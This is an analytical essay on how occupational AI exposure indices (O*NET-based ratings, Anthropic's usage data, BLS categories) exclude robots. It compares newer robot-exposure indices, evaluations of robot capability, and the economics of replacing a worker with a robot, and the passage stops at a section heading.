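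Power plant operators, gas plant operators, air traffic controllers and railway conductors score below the median on β but above the median on the reinforcement-learning index. They watch instruments, choose among a few actions and soon learn whether they chose correctly. Jobs with this combination of scores make up about 3 million (3.3%) of the 93.7 million US positions that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink examined, and they pay less than average.

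These jobs are close to the boundary between software and embodied systems. Gas plants and many vehicles already take electronic commands, so software could take over some of their operators' work without anyone building a robot. Yet drivers of farm machinery, who also spend the day watching a machine and adjusting its controls, score zero. The gate seems to depend partly on whether the task description mentions handling controls, which is a poor guide to whether software could work them. The training method does not require the gate either, since roboticists use reinforcement learning in simulated physics to teach robots to walk and grasp. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink state that they chose to leave robotics out.

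### Why the rankings reversed

In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang (2026) used language models to break 1,961 O\*NET work activities into 15,817 micro-actions, which are steps smaller than a task. A plumber's visit, for example, includes taking the call, choosing tools, finding the leak, cutting out the damaged pipe and collecting payment. They grouped the micro-actions by the similarity of their descriptions, without using any exposure score, and then examined how exposed each group was.

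Physical work with tools was at one extreme and planning and design at the other, with most work in a broad middle. Gao and Huang then applied earlier indices to the same groups, splitting one mixed group into parts. The columns below give the averages for Frey and Osborne's probabilities, the 2023 GPT-4 ratings, and Gao and Huang's own automation index.

| Group of steps | 2013 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
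| Physical work with tools | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Physical monitoring of equipment | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Planning and design | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Data analysis | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The groups that were most exposed in 2013 are now the least exposed, and vice versa. Across individual occupations, however, the 2013 and 2026 scores are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.08, so the ranking as a whole has not reversed.

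Gao and Huang explain the swap with a simple accounting formula. The exposure of an occupation j is

Sⱼ = Σₖ ωₖⱼ × Ψₖ × Γₖ

where k runs over four types of work (language, perception, bodily work, and work that needs a human for social or legal reasons). Here ω is the share of each type in the job, Ψ is how capable machines are at it, and Γ is how much risk institutions will accept in using them. Take a job that is 60% bodily and 40% language, and set Γ to 1. If machines rate 0.8 at language and 0.1 at bodily work, the job scores 0.38. If robots improve to 0.7, it scores 0.74, although the job has not changed. Gao and Huang expect the extremes to swap again if embodied AI matures.

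The formula works as accounting, but it doesn't explain why the value for bodily work fell after 2013. Robots did not get worse, so the obvious candidate is the narrower scope of the later indices. Gao and Huang concede that scope plays a part but argue that it isn't the only cause, partly because Felten's index shows the newer ordering without using language-model ratings. But that index also leaves out robots, so it can't show whether scope alone explains the change. A better argument is that the change in ordering remains when they use O\*NET's job descriptions from March 2014, which rules out changes in the descriptions as the cause.

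A cleaner test would keep the broad scope of the 2013 study but assess what current machines can do. The robot ratings by Sartor and colleagues come close, and their high scores for driving jobs suggest that differences in scope largely explain the reversal, at least for transport work.

### What usage records contain

Records of how people use AI might seem to avoid the problem, because they replace a rater's judgement with behaviour. Anthropic's observed exposure combines records of Claude conversations, and of requests that other companies' software sends to Claude, with the 2023 ratings. Mouchel and colleagues write out the calculation. For each task:

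coverage = (1 if the records contain at least 100 work uses, otherwise 0) × (1 if β is at least 0.5, otherwise 0) × a

The factor a runs from 0.5, when people use Claude only as a helper, to 1, when Claude does the task automatically. Anthropic averages over the job's tasks, weighting each by the time it takes. If a fully automated task takes up half of a job's time, a task where Claude only helps takes up a quarter, and Claude plays no part in the rest, the job scores 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%.

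A driverless forklift would add nothing to this score. It normally doesn't use Claude, so it doesn't appear in the usage records. Even if a developer did use Claude to steer one, and Anthropic matched those requests to the task of moving pallets, the score would still be zero, because the 2023 raters gave that task an E0 and the middle term therefore removes the usage. This filter discards about 3% of the Claude usage that Anthropic recorded, which fell on tasks rated zero. Usage data can therefore lower a job's score but cannot override the raters' rule on manual tasks.

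*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, concludes that a score partly built from theoretical ratings cannot be independent evidence of adoption. In an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi point out that usage on one platform can badly understate what AI can do in sectors that adopt it slowly. Only 7.6% of the tasks they matched to Anthropic's data have any coverage. The other 92% may be tasks that nobody does with AI, that people do with another company's model, or that some other kind of machine already does.

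Microsoft's measure, which Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues published in *Working with AI* (2025), is based on conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. According to BLS, the researchers matched the conversations to O\*NET's work activities, took account of how often the assistant succeeded, and required it to have done or helped with at least a moderate part of the activity. Work activities are broader than tasks, so one activity can cover different kinds of work. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of "execute sales or other financial transactions", which O\*NET assigns to both online merchants and casino cashiers. Evidence that Copilot helps the merchant would also raise the cashier's score, even though the cashier handles the money in person.

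The final version of the Microsoft measure therefore uses a language model to classify tasks as physical or non-physical. This correction is reasonable for an index of chatbots, but it again excludes physical work by rule. Data on robots at work would have to come from other sources, such as robot makers' sales or the robots' own logs.

### The US government's categories

The exposure categories that BLS released in August 2026 draw on five sources: Felten's index, the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, a study by Eisfeldt and colleagues, Anthropic's observed exposure, and the Microsoft measure. These sources do not provide independent evidence about robots. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied the Eloundou rubric with an older OpenAI model, Anthropic uses the 2023 Eloundou ratings as a filter, Microsoft screens out physical tasks, and Felten's list of AI applications contains nothing that handles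 objects.

The way BLS combines its sources would also limit the effect of including a robot rating, which would be an outlier among language-model ratings. For each occupation, BLS takes the median percentile rank from the three theoretical sources and the median from the two usage-based ones, then groups occupations by the two results. Suppose the theoretical ranks for a forklift operator are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.08. The median is 0.05, and it would still be 0.05 if BLS replaced the 0.08 with a robot rating of 0.97. For robots to count, BLS would have to publish robot ratings as a separate dimension.

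Where a source did not cover an occupation, BLS predicted the missing rank from the other sources and the occupation's broad group. These predictions account for 211 of 4,155 values and affect 75 of 831 occupations, so they matter less than the choice of sources.

### The reply that the scope is declared

These indices were never presented as ratings of what robots can do. Eloundou and colleagues state that they focus on language models rather than on automation more broadly, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink list robotics among the things outside their scope. Mouchel and colleagues warn that a low score for physical work is "not … evidence that the work is safe from change", and BLS gives a similar warning. A zero for a stonemason is therefore a correct answer to the question the raters were asked.

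The reply is weaker as a defence of how people use the scores. BLS publishes its categories to help with career planning, and a young person planning a career would want to know about every technology that could reduce demand for a job. BLS explains "Low" as a poor match with the capabilities of "AI models", but does not say that these models have no bodies. It lists as a limitation that most sources leave out image and video generation, but does not mention robots.

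Lund and colleagues find a similar gap in policy research. Studies of which workers will need support keep using the 2023 scores, sometimes without mentioning the limits that Eloundou and colleagues stated. Lund and colleagues group those limits under three headings: the age of the scores, their dependence on US job descriptions, and the assumption that a job is a set of separate tasks. None of the three concerns embodied systems, so a policymaker who followed Lund and colleagues' advice exactly could still overlook robots.

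Using these indices to allocate retraining money could do harm. If a government offered support to workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers would qualify under the 2023 ratings, and 0.5% would qualify under the version of Mouchel and colleagues' index that they tuned to Claude usage. In the highest-paid fifth, the share would rise from 34.2% to 38.4%. That may be the right result if the programme is meant to help people whose work chatbots are changing, but if it is meant to help people whose work machines are taking over, it would exclude most warehouse workers.

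Index developers sometimes describe their results more broadly than their declared scope allows. Anthropic's report on observed exposure says that some tasks "remain beyond AI's reach", including pruning trees and operating farm machinery. This claim is about AI in general but is based on data about a chatbot, and Anthropic's later index of robots gives a different picture of driving. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink begin their paper by asking which jobs AI can learn to do, for every occupation in the US economy, but they score 43.9% of the tasks as zero because learning to do them would require a body.

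So the indices are mostly not wrong, but their presentation is partly misleading. For each job, index makers could report both the average score of the tasks they rated on their merits and the share of tasks that got zero because they were physical. The forklift operator would then appear as "0.5 on one task, eight tasks not rated for robots" instead of as 0.06, and readers could see that the low score came mostly from the index's definition.

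Combining indices of different scope may also improve prediction. Lund and colleagues report that Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) found that no single exposure score predicted unemployment risk well, while a weighted combination that included Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained about 30% of the differences between occupations. This is consistent with the view that language-model scores leave out something important, but it doesn't show that the missing part is robots.

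### Manual workers as the comparison group

The limited scope of these indices can distort research even when researchers understand it. To estimate AI's effect on employment, economists often compare workers in exposed and unexposed jobs before and after ChatGPT appeared, using the unexposed group to estimate what would have happened without AI. That group consists largely of manual workers because the indices rate work done by hand as unexposed, and robots may be replacing some of these workers.

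Here is an invented case. Language models raise unemployment among exposed office workers by one percentage point.

| Group | Unemployment before | Unemployment after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed office workers | 3.0% | 4.0% | +1.0 |
| Manual workers, if robots displace nobody | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0 |
| Manual workers, if robots displace some | 4.0% | 4.6% | +0.6 |

The estimated effect of AI is the change in the exposed group minus the change in the comparison group. It is 1.0 point if robots displace nobody and 0.4 points if they displace some. Language models did the same damage in both cases, and in the second case machines did more damage overall, yet the estimate is less than half as large. In general:

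estimate = A − s × d

A is the true effect on exposed workers, s is the share of the comparison group whose jobs robots have reached, and d is the rise in unemployment in those jobs. The 0.6 in the table could arise if robots had reached a fifth of the manual workers and raised their unemployment by three percentage points.

Anthropic's study of observed exposure has this design, comparing the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who have zero coverage. The unemployment gap between the two groups has barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and Anthropic reports no significant effect. Anthropic says the method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, but would not attribute to AI a rise in unemployment that affected all workers equally. The study would therefore find no effect if chatbots and robots raised unemployment at the same time and by similar amounts in different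 jobs.

The US has roughly 131 million employees in the wage statistics that Mouchel and colleagues use, so 30% is about 39 million people. To hide a one-point effect, robots would need to have put some 390,000 more of them out of work, and those people would have to remain unemployed. That is about half of the 770,800 forklift and industrial truck operators whom O\*NET counted in 2023. Anthropic estimates that robots are still cost-competitive for very few tasks, so displacement on that scale is unlikely so far, and the bias in today's studies is probably small. The bias would grow if robots became cheaper, which is when researchers would most want a reliable figure.

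The comparison group can also make AI's harm to exposed workers look too large. If a building boom created many construction jobs, for example, exposed office workers would look worse off by comparison. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more in Anthropic's unexposed group than in the exposed one, so factors other than AI clearly affect the unexposed group's employment.

Other employment studies are vulnerable to different degrees. Dominski and Lee (2025), as summarised by Lund and colleagues, found that employment fell by a further 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points for every ten-point increase in exposure. Their regression has no named comparison group, but its slope depends partly on the least exposed occupations. If robots are cutting jobs in those occupations and the exposure measure ignores robots, the slope flattens and the effect of AI looks smaller.

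Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records split by age and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% to 16% in exposed occupations. Robots that displace warehouse workers would distort a comparison of young programmers with young warehouse workers, but not a comparison of younger and older programmers. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) at the Yale Budget Lab tracked how the mix of occupations changes over time, without using exposure groups, and found no remarkable change. Job losses to robots would appear in their data, although the mix alone would not identify the cause.

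Researchers who need an unexposed group could choose occupations that score low for exposure to both language models and robots. Lifeguards would probably stay in the group and forklift operators would drop out. If the estimated effect of AI barely changed, the bias from treating robot-exposed occupations as unexposed would be small. If the estimate grew, earlier studies would have understated the effect.

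## Indices that rate robots directly

Economists long scored jobs for robot exposure using patents or counts of installed machines, which mostly reflect the factory robots of earlier decades. Two teams published newer scores within weeks of each other in autumn 2026. Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff at Anthropic rated which job tasks robots can do today. Sartor and colleagues rated how closely the skills robot makers are working towards match the abilities that jobs require. Both teams give truck drivers high scores, but their scores for repair workers differ sharply.

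### Robot skills matched to human abilities

Sartor and colleagues used the method behind Felten's AI index, which links technologies to O\*NET's 52 abilities and weights the abilities by how much each occupation uses them. They replaced Felten's ten software applications with 16 robot capabilities, which a language model extracted from 78 academic, industry and standards documents and sorted into eight domains. The manipulation domain has four capabilities, from grasping to working with soft materials. Others include moving over the ground, planning a route, sensing force, reasoning about a task and working physically alongside people.

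A second model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored how closely each capability relates to each ability, from 0 to 4. It scored each of the 832 pairs 20 times, five times in the role of each of four professionals, such as a robotics engineer and an occupational therapist. The researchers averaged each pair's scores, divided by four and added up the results for each ability, so the highest possible total is 16. Manual dexterity, for example, totals 7.00, with 1.00 from each of the four manipulation capabilities, 0.97 from physical collaboration with people and small amounts from the rest.

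Some of these totals look odd. Deductive reasoning (5.75) adds more to robot exposure than static strength (3.51), and stamina adds only 2.08, although motors don't tire. A high total means that many robot skills relate to the ability, not that robots are better at it than people.

Pile-driver operators rank as the most exposed of the 774 occupations, followed by sewing machine operators and hand sewers. Tree trimmers and airline pilots are also in the top twenty. Telemarketers, who top the language-model version of Felten's index, are third from the bottom.

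### Why the ranking reverses AI exposure

Across 22 broad job families, the robot ranking correlates at −0.93 with the language-model version of Felten's index, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. Construction and mining jobs are the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to language models, while computer and mathematical jobs are the most exposed to language models and among the least exposed to robots.

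Part of this reversal is arithmetic. Both indices spread an occupation's weight over O\*NET's abilities and divide by the total, so a job with more weight on physical abilities has less on mental ones. Suppose abilities came in only two kinds, and a share p of a job's weight fell on the physical kind. Take invented relatedness totals of 6 (physical) and 3 (mental) for robots, and 2 (physical) and 7 (mental) for software:

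robot exposure = 6p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 3p

software exposure = 2p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 5p

Any increase in p raises robot exposure and lowers software exposure, so the correlation would be exactly −1 regardless of what the machines could do in practice. The real calculation has 52 abilities with 52 different totals, which weakens the correlation.

Sartor and colleagues rebuilt the index without the robot capabilities, scoring the 19 physical and movement-related abilities 1 and all the others 0. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the original, so most of the information in the robot ranking is about how physical each job is, which O\*NET records without any reference to robots. Including the robot capabilities mainly changes the ranking of particular jobs. Pilots and air traffic controllers move up because many robot skills involve a sense of position and depth, and dancers and fitness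 trainers move down because strength and stamina count for little.

This also helps to explain why removing one capability at a time barely changes the ranking. Removing physical collaboration, the most influential of the 16 capabilities, moved the average occupation by 2.5 percentile points, and removing force sensing moved it by 0.4. Capabilities in the same domain can stand in for one another, so the researchers also removed whole domains. Removing manipulation moved the average occupation by 11.6 points, and 36% of the most exposed tenth of occupations left that group. When every domain counts equally, however many capabilities it contains, movement over ground, air and water matters almost as much as manipulation.

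These tests are useful for guessing which advances in robotics would affect the most jobs. They are weak evidence that the ranking is right, because a ranking that mostly reflects how physical each job is would change little if any single robot skill were removed.

Robot exposure falls as pay rises, with a rank correlation of −0.42. The correlation with schooling is stronger, at −0.71. Occupations with the lowest educational requirements average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean exposure, and those with the highest average 1.22 below it. Exposure is also higher in occupations that employ few women. Creative ability has the strongest correlation, at −0.85, but this is partly a result of the method, because the researchers measure creative ability as a share of the same ability weights they use to calculate exposure.

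The geography of robot exposure also differs from that of AI exposure. In New York City, 62% of workers are in industries with low robot exposure and 58% in industries with high AI exposure. In Indiana and Kentucky, almost a quarter of workers are in industries with high robot exposure.

Sartor and colleagues describe their index as a ranking rather than a measure of absolute exposure, but also as an upper bound. These descriptions fit together only loosely, because a ranking has no absolute level that could serve as a bound. About half of occupations will score above average however capable robots become, so a high score does not show that a robot can do the job.

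The index can also miss automation that works differently from a person. Bank tellers and casino cage workers score lower on it than on Anthropic's index, although machines have counted and dispensed cash for decades without needing a teller's abilities.

### Tasks that robots can do today

For Anthropic's index, Claude rated O\*NET tasks one by one. According to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the index, the ratings cover about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations and account for how long each task takes and how many people work in each job. Physical tasks make up 46% of US working hours, and robots can do 74% of that work, which gives the headline figure of 34% of all hours.

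The ratings distinguish three kinds of setting. The shares below are approximate, and the last column divides each share of hours by 46%.

| Most demanding setting in which robots can do the task | Example | Share of all working hours | Share of physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | An assembly line designed for the robot | 23% | 50% |
| Structured | An orderly warehouse | 10% | 22% |
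| Unstructured | A public road | 1% | 2% |
| None yet | | 12% | 26% |

Two-thirds of the 34% therefore depends on workplaces designed around the robot, and many of the people who do these tasks work elsewhere. A robot that can sort parts on a purpose-built line is of little use to a small workshop that handles a different part every day, but the workshop's hours may still count towards the total.

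The headline figure is also a poor gauge of progress. If robots became flexible enough to do half of the purpose-built work in ordinary warehouses, the structured share would rise from 10% to 21.5% and employers could use robots in many more places, but the headline figure would still be 34%.

Anthropic estimates that about 80% of working time is exposed to robots or language models. The remaining fifth is highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack. If language models can do none of the physical work, the 12% of hours that robots cannot do in any setting makes up more than half of that fifth. The 80% combines office work that a chatbot can already do with factory work that robots could do only in a new building.

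Driving and warehouse jobs score high on the index. Robots can do 97% of the work in packing jobs, according to 최. Nursing and general repair jobs score low because robots can do little of the work even in highly controlled places. Cost separately limits the use of robots much more, since they are cost-competitive for few of these tasks.

The two robot indices have a rank correlation of 0.78 across 774 occupations and 0.87 across the 22 job families. They differ most on precise clinical work. Dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists score high on Sartor and colleagues' index and close to zero on Anthropic's, as one would expect if their work needs steady hands and no robot has done it.

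### Physical difficulty in broader AI indices

A general index of AI exposure can include robots if its definition of AI is broad enough. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares what AI can do in nine cognitive, social and physical domains with what each occupation requires. The difference is the occupation's "AI Capability Gap", and a small gap means high potential exposure over the next five to ten years. Gaps are smallest in routine information processing and administrative work, and largest in work that needs contextual judgement, an understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions. Some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics, machine vision and embodied AI.

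A single score for the gap between AI and a job's requirements can hide which abilities AI lacks. Suppose AI scores 3 in language and 2 in handling objects on an invented scale of 1 to 5. A clerk's job requires 4 in language and 1 in handling, and a packer's job requires 2 in language and 3 in handling. AI falls short of each job by one point in total, but automating the clerk's job would require better language models, while automating the packer's would require better robot hands. The two jobs could lose work decades apart, so a reader needs the gaps by domain as well as the total.

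Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Economic Reach*, keep the dimensions apart from the start. They rate each piece of work separately for how much reasoning it needs, how hard it is to deploy a machine physically, and how far rules and professional standards restrict AI. Each scale runs from 0 to 4. The scale for deployment difficulty is the relevant one for robots:

| Level | What the work requires | Example |
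|---|---|---|
| D0 | Nothing physical | Drafting a legal brief |
| D1 | Sensing or moving through a place, without handling particular objects | Monitoring a site |
| D2 | Handling objects in a workspace that an engineer could fully control | Moving parts at a fixed station |
| D3 | Handling objects in variable surroundings | Sorting recycling by hand |
| D4 | Sensing, moving and handling at once, when a five-second pause would cause failure | Catching a falling patient |

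The examples for D1, D2 and D4 are illustrations. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga also split O\*NET's tasks into smaller activities, which gives 23,850 units to rate. For the task of diagnosing and repairing heating systems, they rate the diagnosis as D0, because a technician can reason about a fault without touching anything, and the repair as D3, although it takes less judgement. A single score for the whole task would average an activity that software can already help with and one that needs better robots.

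The taxonomy is based on what it would take for AI to halve the time a worker spends, so it measures help as much as substitution. Its rating for driving is also ambiguous. Truck driving could be D1, because the driver moves through a place without handling objects, or D4, because a five-second pause on a motorway could kill someone. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite the self-driving taxi company Waymo, with more than 450,000 paid rides a week, as evidence of progress at D3. Driving doesn't fit the scale's assumed order of difficulty, which rises from navigation to handling to fast combined action.

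### Five jobs compared

In the table below, the first two columns of figures are averages for the job family each job belongs to, in standard deviations from the mean. Packers and truck drivers are in the same family, so they share a score. The deployment levels are illustrations, not published ratings, and apply the definitions above to each job's main work.

| Job | Robot exposure, from Sartor and colleagues | Language-model exposure, from Felten's index | What robots can do today, from Anthropic | Deployment difficulty, after Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga |
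|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packers | 1.01 | −0.73 | High: 97% of the work | D2 |
| Truck drivers | 1.01 | −0.73 | High | D1, D3 or D4 |
| Repair workers | 0.92 | −0.84 | Low | D3 |
| Nursing aides | 0.00 | −0.36 | Low | D3 and D4 |
| Programmers | −1.11 | 1.45 | Hardly any physical work to rate | D0 |

A language-model index would give the first four jobs fairly similar, below-average scores. But packers and truck drivers are exposed on both robot indices, while nursing aides are exposed on neither.

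Sartor and colleagues give repair workers almost the same score as truck drivers, while Anthropic gives them a low one. Much of the gap arises because GPT-OSS-20B had to assume that the robot already had each capability, whereas Claude's ratings depend on what robots have shown they can do. Repair work draws on precise tool control, steady hands, and noticing when something is wrong, and all three have high totals. A repair worker's abilities overlap with what roboticists want to build.

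The abilities method also adds up capabilities as if they were separate, and the researchers acknowledge that it cannot represent a task that needs several at once. Repairs nearly always need several. Suppose a robot repairing a boiler succeeds nine times in ten at each of five steps: finding the fault, reaching it, removing the old part, fitting the new one and testing the result. It would complete all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and leave the other repairs unfinished.

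Whether a robot can do a task also depends on the workplace. Rivière and Denain report that the battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs, at human speed and with 99% reliability by the company's account. Connecting cables inside a cramped computer case, where the robot can barely see the port, is still far from practical use. Both tasks require the same finger dexterity, though a factory worker does something like the first and a repair technician does the second. O\*NET lists cramped workspaces as a condition of the job rather than an ability, so an index built only from abilities omits them, even though they helped lower the risk scores of plumbers and electricians in Frey and Osborne's index.

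Nursing aides have close to average robot exposure because their work mixes lifting and moving people with talking to them. Physical collaboration with people affects Sartor's ranking more than any other capability, and it is the one an aide's replacement would need most. Machines may still take over some of the work, such as pushing patients around a hospital. Autonomous wheelchairs already do a similar job at Narita Airport in Japan, where they take passengers between floors.

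### The ratings against what robots do

Rivière and Denain, at the research institute Epoch AI, provide the best outside check on these ratings, although their assessment dates from February 2026. They graded 14 tasks in five stages, from early research to production, after reviewing the evidence on reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which means coping with new objects and places. They excluded robots that follow a fixed script or a remote operator. Four of the 14 tasks had reached pilot or production use. Six of the 14 show the range:

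| Task | Stage | Speed compared with a person | Transfer to new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | Close to human | Thousands of object types, in a space designed around the robot |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Validated in the lab | About four times slower | None shown |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | From 60% of human speed for napkins to ten times slower or worse for jeans | New items in a new home |
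| Inserting keys, straws or cards | Significant limits in the lab | Three to five times slower | None shown |
| Connecting cables inside a computer | Significant limits in the lab | 27 seconds per plug in an easier test | Accessible ports only |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | No robot has done the full task | None shown |

These grades support Anthropic's ranking of jobs fairly well. Robots pick warehouse goods with more than 99% reliability, according to roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed, and self-driving taxis and mining trucks operate commercially. The weak results for cables, keys and furniture fit the low score for repair work. The grades fit Sartor's index less well. Construction is its most exposed job family, but Rivière and Denain describe building sites as unstructured and constantly changing places where robots are mostly limited to single steps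 such as bricklaying or surveying.

Rivière and Denain found four of 14 tasks deployed, while Anthropic estimated that robots can do 74% of physical work. The 14 tasks are not a random sample of jobs, since Rivière and Denain chose many of them to test general skills and six are household chores. They also weighed how well robots cope with new objects and places, whereas a purpose-built line is enough for a high rating from Claude. If Anthropic had counted only structured and unstructured settings, its estimate would have been about 24%, much closer to Rivière and Denain's account.

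Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain do not regard this as the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But the longer day makes up for only part of the difference. In 20 hours, a robot four times slower than a person does five human hours of work. A robot matches an eight-hour worker's daily output only if it is no more than 2.5 times slower. For parcel sorting, an employer would have needed nearly two robots to replace one person, before considering what either costs.

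Robots have improved since February, especially in the autumn. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) uses five benchmarks to track the software that turns camera images into robot movements. The share of tasks that the best software completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by late November. Precision tasks, the weak point in Rivière and Denain's assessment, saw no measurable progress over that year. In the next three months, the leading system's odds of success on these tasks, measured against an older robot model, rose 21-fold. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of all software designed specifically for robots.

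In July, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, had language models directly steer a simulated robot arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The models completed between 0 and 5.5% of these tasks. They did far better when they supervised a separate robot-control model, but the combination still did worse overall than the control model alone.

Some of the low ratings for precise manual work may therefore already be out of date. Even with the new results, robots are still far from replacing workers. Playground reports that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. A system that succeeds 80% of the time would mishandle one parcel in five. Robots also did poorly at household work in the spring. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found that humanoids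 failed at about 88% of household tasks.

Robot demonstrations have rarely tested transfer, which Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark that does. Each language model controls a simulated humanoid and practises every household or industrial task five times. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, with only its own notes and code from practice. Scores from tests like this could show which work is moving from Anthropic's purpose-built category to the structured one, a change that the 34% total would not reflect.

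### Ratings without a measured answer

Language models produced the ratings in both robot indices and in Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's taxonomy, and nobody has correct answers to check them against. Researchers do have a partial check for language-model exposure. Sartor and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, in which experienced workers judged whether language models' output on real job tasks was acceptable. Multiplying the share of suitable tasks by the share of acceptable answers gives 12% of tasks for construction and 52% for computer and mathematical jobs. The resulting ranking of job families has a correlation of 0.91 with Felten's index.

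The check also showed that Felten's index ranks legal work too high. The index puts it second among the 22 job families, but the workers' judgements put it tenth, because they accepted only about half of the models' legal work. No one has had robots attempt a sample of O\*NET's physical tasks in the same way, so a similar mistake about mechanics or cooks would be hard to spot. Such a test would also be expensive, because every attempt needs a robot and a workplace.

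Researchers have mostly checked these ratings by comparing one judge with another. When a second language model, Qwen3-14B, repeated the scoring for Sartor and colleagues, its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals for individual pairs and 0.98 for occupations. The occupation figure offers limited reassurance, because a crude division into physical and non-physical abilities already reproduces the ranking at 0.93, so any rater that can tell the two apart would come close.

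The researchers also asked seven people to rate 50 of the pairs. These ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's scores, which is respectable for such a small survey. But the people gave higher scores than the model to 82% of the pairs, and lower scores to the few pairs that the model rated highest. Neil Thompson, one of the index's three authors, and Harry Lyu found the same pattern in a separate 2026 study, in which language models judging occupations put items in the right order but at the wrong level.

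This matters more for Anthropic's index than for Sartor's, because a consistently generous rater inflates a share of working hours without changing a ranking. The 23% of hours that depend on purpose-built settings are the most sensitive part, because the rater has to imagine how far an employer could redesign the workplace, with no obvious limit. If a stricter rater rejected half of those hours, the total would fall from 34% to 22.5%, and the share of physical work that robots can do would fall from 74% to 49%.

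A language model's ratings of robots could be too high or too low. They could be too high because the model learns about robots mainly from what people have published, and companies publish their successes, often as short edited videos. They could be too low because the model's knowledge stops at some date, and robots have lately improved within months. Human experts have been too pessimistic as well. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a set of household challenges says he "wildly underestimated" what simple robots without a sense of touch could do. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but robots learned both from video demonstrations. Yet Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence, the company whose robots did most of these tasks, had an average success rate of only about 52% on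 them, so a rater who asked whether robots "can" turn a key could defend either answer.

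## Cost estimates and their sensitivity to robot prices

Anthropic estimates that robots can do work that fills 34% of US working hours, but that the work they can do more cheaply than people fills only 0.3%. Most exposure indices leave out robots, and how much this matters depends largely on whether the 0.3% stays small.

### What it costs to replace one worker

An employer cannot compare a robot's price with a wage directly, because the two buy different amounts of work. According to 中村 (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, a Japanese press report, Anthropic solved this by estimating the yearly cost of having robots do as much work as one person, including purchase, installation, upkeep, power and supervision. A simple version of the calculation is

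cost per worker-equivalent = ((P + I) ÷ L + M + E + S) ÷ q

P is the robot's price, I is the cost of installation and L is the number of years the robot lasts. M, E and S are the yearly costs of upkeep, energy and supervision. The divisor q is the robot's yearly output relative to that of one full-time worker:

q = relative speed × (robot's hours ÷ worker's hours)

Rivière and Denain found that a robot sorted parcels at a quarter of a person's speed. If it runs 20 hours a day, its q is 0.25 × 20 ÷ 8, or 0.625. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, uses the example of a $90,000 robot with a five-year life and quotes $30 an hour as the full cost of a worker. The other dollar figures below are invented.

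| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Robot: $90,000 over five years | $18,000 |
| Installation: $60,000 over five years | $12,000 |
| Upkeep | $9,000 |
| Energy | $1,000 |
| Supervision: one person for every ten robots, 5,000 hours a year | $15,000 |
| **Total** | **$55,000** |

The robot costs $88,000 per worker-equivalent ($55,000 ÷ 0.625), 47% more than the $60,000 cost of a person who works 2,000 hours. The next table varies one input at a time.

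| Change | Cost per worker-equivalent |
|---|---|
| None | $88,000 |
| Installation costs 70% less | $74,600 |
| One person supervises 30 robots | $72,000 |
| The robot costs 70% less | $67,800 |
| The robot works at half a person's speed | $44,000 |
| The robot runs for only one eight-hour shift | $181,600 |

Even if the robot were free, the remaining costs would be $59,200 per worker-equivalent, barely less than the worker costs. The purchase price is only one of five cost items, but all five are divided by the robot's output, so doubling its speed halves the cost per worker-equivalent.

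The same arithmetic explains why published figures for a robot's hourly cost differ so much. Minevich reports $2 from the consultancy Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from JPMorgan, and more than $35 from early industrial deployments. Roland Berger's figure covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance but not the robot itself. JPMorgan also estimates that it takes about two humanoids to match one worker, so an hour's worth of human work would cost $20 to $24.

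In a stock-market filing, Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, estimates that its next robot will cost about $400,000 over a five-year life, which comes to $40 an hour on one shift and $20 on two. If the robot gets as much done in an hour as a worker who costs $30 an hour, it is cheaper only if it runs for more than about 2,700 hours a year. If it took two robots to match the worker, each would have to run for more than about 5,300 hours a year, or over 20 hours a day, five days a week.

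### Fixed costs and small employers

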